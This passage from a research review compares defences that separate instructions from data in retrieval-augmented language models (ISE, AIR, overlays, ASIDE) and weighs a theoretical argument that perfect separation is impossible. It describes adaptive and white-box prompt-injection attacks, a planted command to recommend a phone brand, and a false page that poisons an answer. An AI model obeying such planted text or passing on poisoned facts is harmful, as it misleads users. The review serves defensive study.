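The ASIDE tests used only attacks that were fixed in advance. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) tested ISE against white-box attackers, who tune a string to make the model obey a command. These attacks succeeded 38% of the time against ISE, compared with 64% against a model that used plain text labels and 79% against one that relied on special markers.

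Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspect that a role signal loses its effect when the model receives it only at the input. Their method, AIR, adds a learned role vector at every layer. With three roles, this adds about 400,000 parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. In white-box tests on three models, the attack success rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with earlier methods. Kariyappa and Suh compared AIR with special markers and ISE, but not with ASIDE.

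Penman also marks text inside the layers but leaves the original model unchanged. Small trained networks, called overlays, adjust the activations of marked tokens at every layer except the first. With the overlay, Qwen3.5-9B's separation score on SEP rose from 24.3% to 98.8%, while utility stayed at about 93%. The high score is partly due to SEP's similarity to the overlay's training data, as Penman acknowledges.

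In the same study, Penman fine-tuned the model on the same data but replaced the overlay with special markers in the text. Separation was almost as high, at 98.1%, but utility fell to 68.4%. Training on injected commands was therefore enough to make the model ignore them in this test. The overlay's advantage was that the model kept following extra requests from the user.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the overlay. Injected commands that another language model had rewritten to get past it succeeded on 10.8% of items, compared with 97% without the overlay. A white-box attack succeeded on 72% of 50 items, which fell to 14% after Penman trained the overlay on attacks.

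Marking text can also make answers less accurate. With every passage marked, accuracy fell from 85% to 77% in prompts of about 16,000 tokens and from 80% to 71.5% in prompts of about 32,000. In some of these errors, the model answered with a sentence from the wrong passage. Accuracy did not change significantly in prompts of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, so an operator could avoid most of the loss by retrieving fewer or shorter documents.

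According to Penman, the software in production systems usually has information about which text came from outside, but passes it to the model as tokens, the same form as the text itself. Penman also cites a 2026 benchmark, PIArena, on which frontier models followed between 31% and 92% of injected instructions, even though some had been trained to resist them. For now, an operator who wants role-marked embeddings will probably need an open model and the means to fine-tune it.

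### The argument that perfect separation is impossible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no ordinary language model can be guaranteed to resist every prompt injection. They focus on control decisions, such as refusing a request, using a tool or saving something to memory. Rewording or re-encoding an untrusted text without changing its meaning should not change these decisions. The argument, published in June 2026, has three premises:

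- Instructions and outside text go through the same embedding table and the same layers.
- The model has no record of where each token came from that an attacker can't forge.
- The model's control decisions come from those same layers.

Pant and colleagues begin by arguing that the model can't always recover a token's origin. If both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

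error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of trusted and untrusted text representations differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A TV of 0.9 would mean an error rate of at least 5%.

Instructions and documents share many words, so their embeddings overlap when taken straight from the table. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. But a model's decisions depend on later layers, which incorporate context, and the paper assumes the overlap there without proving it. In measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of text were furthest apart in an early layer and closer again near the end. These measurements don't establish the assumption, because two groups can be close together without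 overlapping.

In any useful RAG system, outside text affects the computation behind control decisions, since the generator has to read the documents to answer from them. But a document can affect that computation without the model following instructions in it.

Pant and colleagues then point out that a text can be reworded or re-encoded in endless ways, while training covers only a limited number, so good behaviour on the training examples can't prove that the model will behave well on all the others. This conclusion also follows, though the same argument applies to almost anything a model learns from examples.

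These steps show that training alone can't guarantee complete protection. The proof's final step concludes that the model must fail on at least one pair of texts, but this doesn't follow. Testing a calculator on a thousand sums can't prove that it will get every sum right, but it still might. For example, a model that refused every tool request would make the same decision about tools however an attacker worded a document.

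The paper's experiment doesn't fill this gap. Five kinds of injection changed the length and wording of replies from two models, but both models kept refusing the harmful requests. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that these changes don't strictly violate their security property. They also cite earlier work in which meaningless strings made real models stop refusing. That work is good evidence that current models can fail, but it can't show that every possible model will.

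### Whether ASIDE escapes the argument

Pant and colleagues say their theorem doesn't apply to ASIDE, because ASIDE gives data tokens different embeddings that an attacker can't forge. ASIDE does fall outside the theorem's premises, and ISE should too, since its role vectors aren't part of the text either.

A model can still be unsafe even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. ASIDE marks each token's source unambiguously, but documents still pass through the same layers as instructions, and the model still learns how to treat each role from a limited set of examples. Pant and colleagues also require the mark to survive through every layer. ASIDE applies the rotation only once, at the input. Zverev and colleagues found that its effects lasted, but nothing in the design forces later layers to preserve them.

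Identifying the data isn't enough to stop attacks. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a classifier could tell data from instructions perfectly from the start, yet the model followed 41% of the StruQ commands.

A program outside the model can enforce stricter limits. For example, if it blocks all payments, no document can cause one, whatever the model outputs. But such a program doesn't check whether the model's answers are true.

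### A hidden command and a false fact

Suppose a user asks "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the retriever finds a page that correctly names Sam Altman but also contains a sentence telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand of phone. The software labels the question as an instruction and the page as data, and ASIDE rotates the embedding of every token in the page. If the training has worked, the generator treats the sentence about phones as part of the page's content and answers "Sam Altman".

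Now suppose the retriever finds a page stating that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. The software again labels the page as data, and ASIDE rotates its tokens in the same way. The page contains no instructions for the generator to ignore, only a false answer to the user's question. The generator therefore answers "Tim Cook", as the attacker intended, even though it has separated instructions from data correctly.

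Better separation wouldn't prevent this, because the generator must still be able to use the documents. Penman trained the overlay to preserve that ability. Qwen3.5-9B answered questions about Wikipedia passages almost as well when they were marked (F1 of 48.4, compared with 48.8), and it copied all 500 test passages exactly. It would presumably use a false passage just as readily. The security property that Pant and colleagues define also allows a document's meaning to influence the model, so a wrong answer based on a false document doesn't violate it.

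Training the generator to ignore everything labelled as data would protect it against the page about Tim Cook, but it would then ignore accurate pages too, which would defeat the purpose of retrieval. More detailed labels might help a little. Wu and colleagues suggest separate roles for web pages and for the output of software tools, and an operator could add another for the company's own files. The generator could then be trained to rely on those files more than on the open web, but a false document added by an insider would get the same label as the company's other files.
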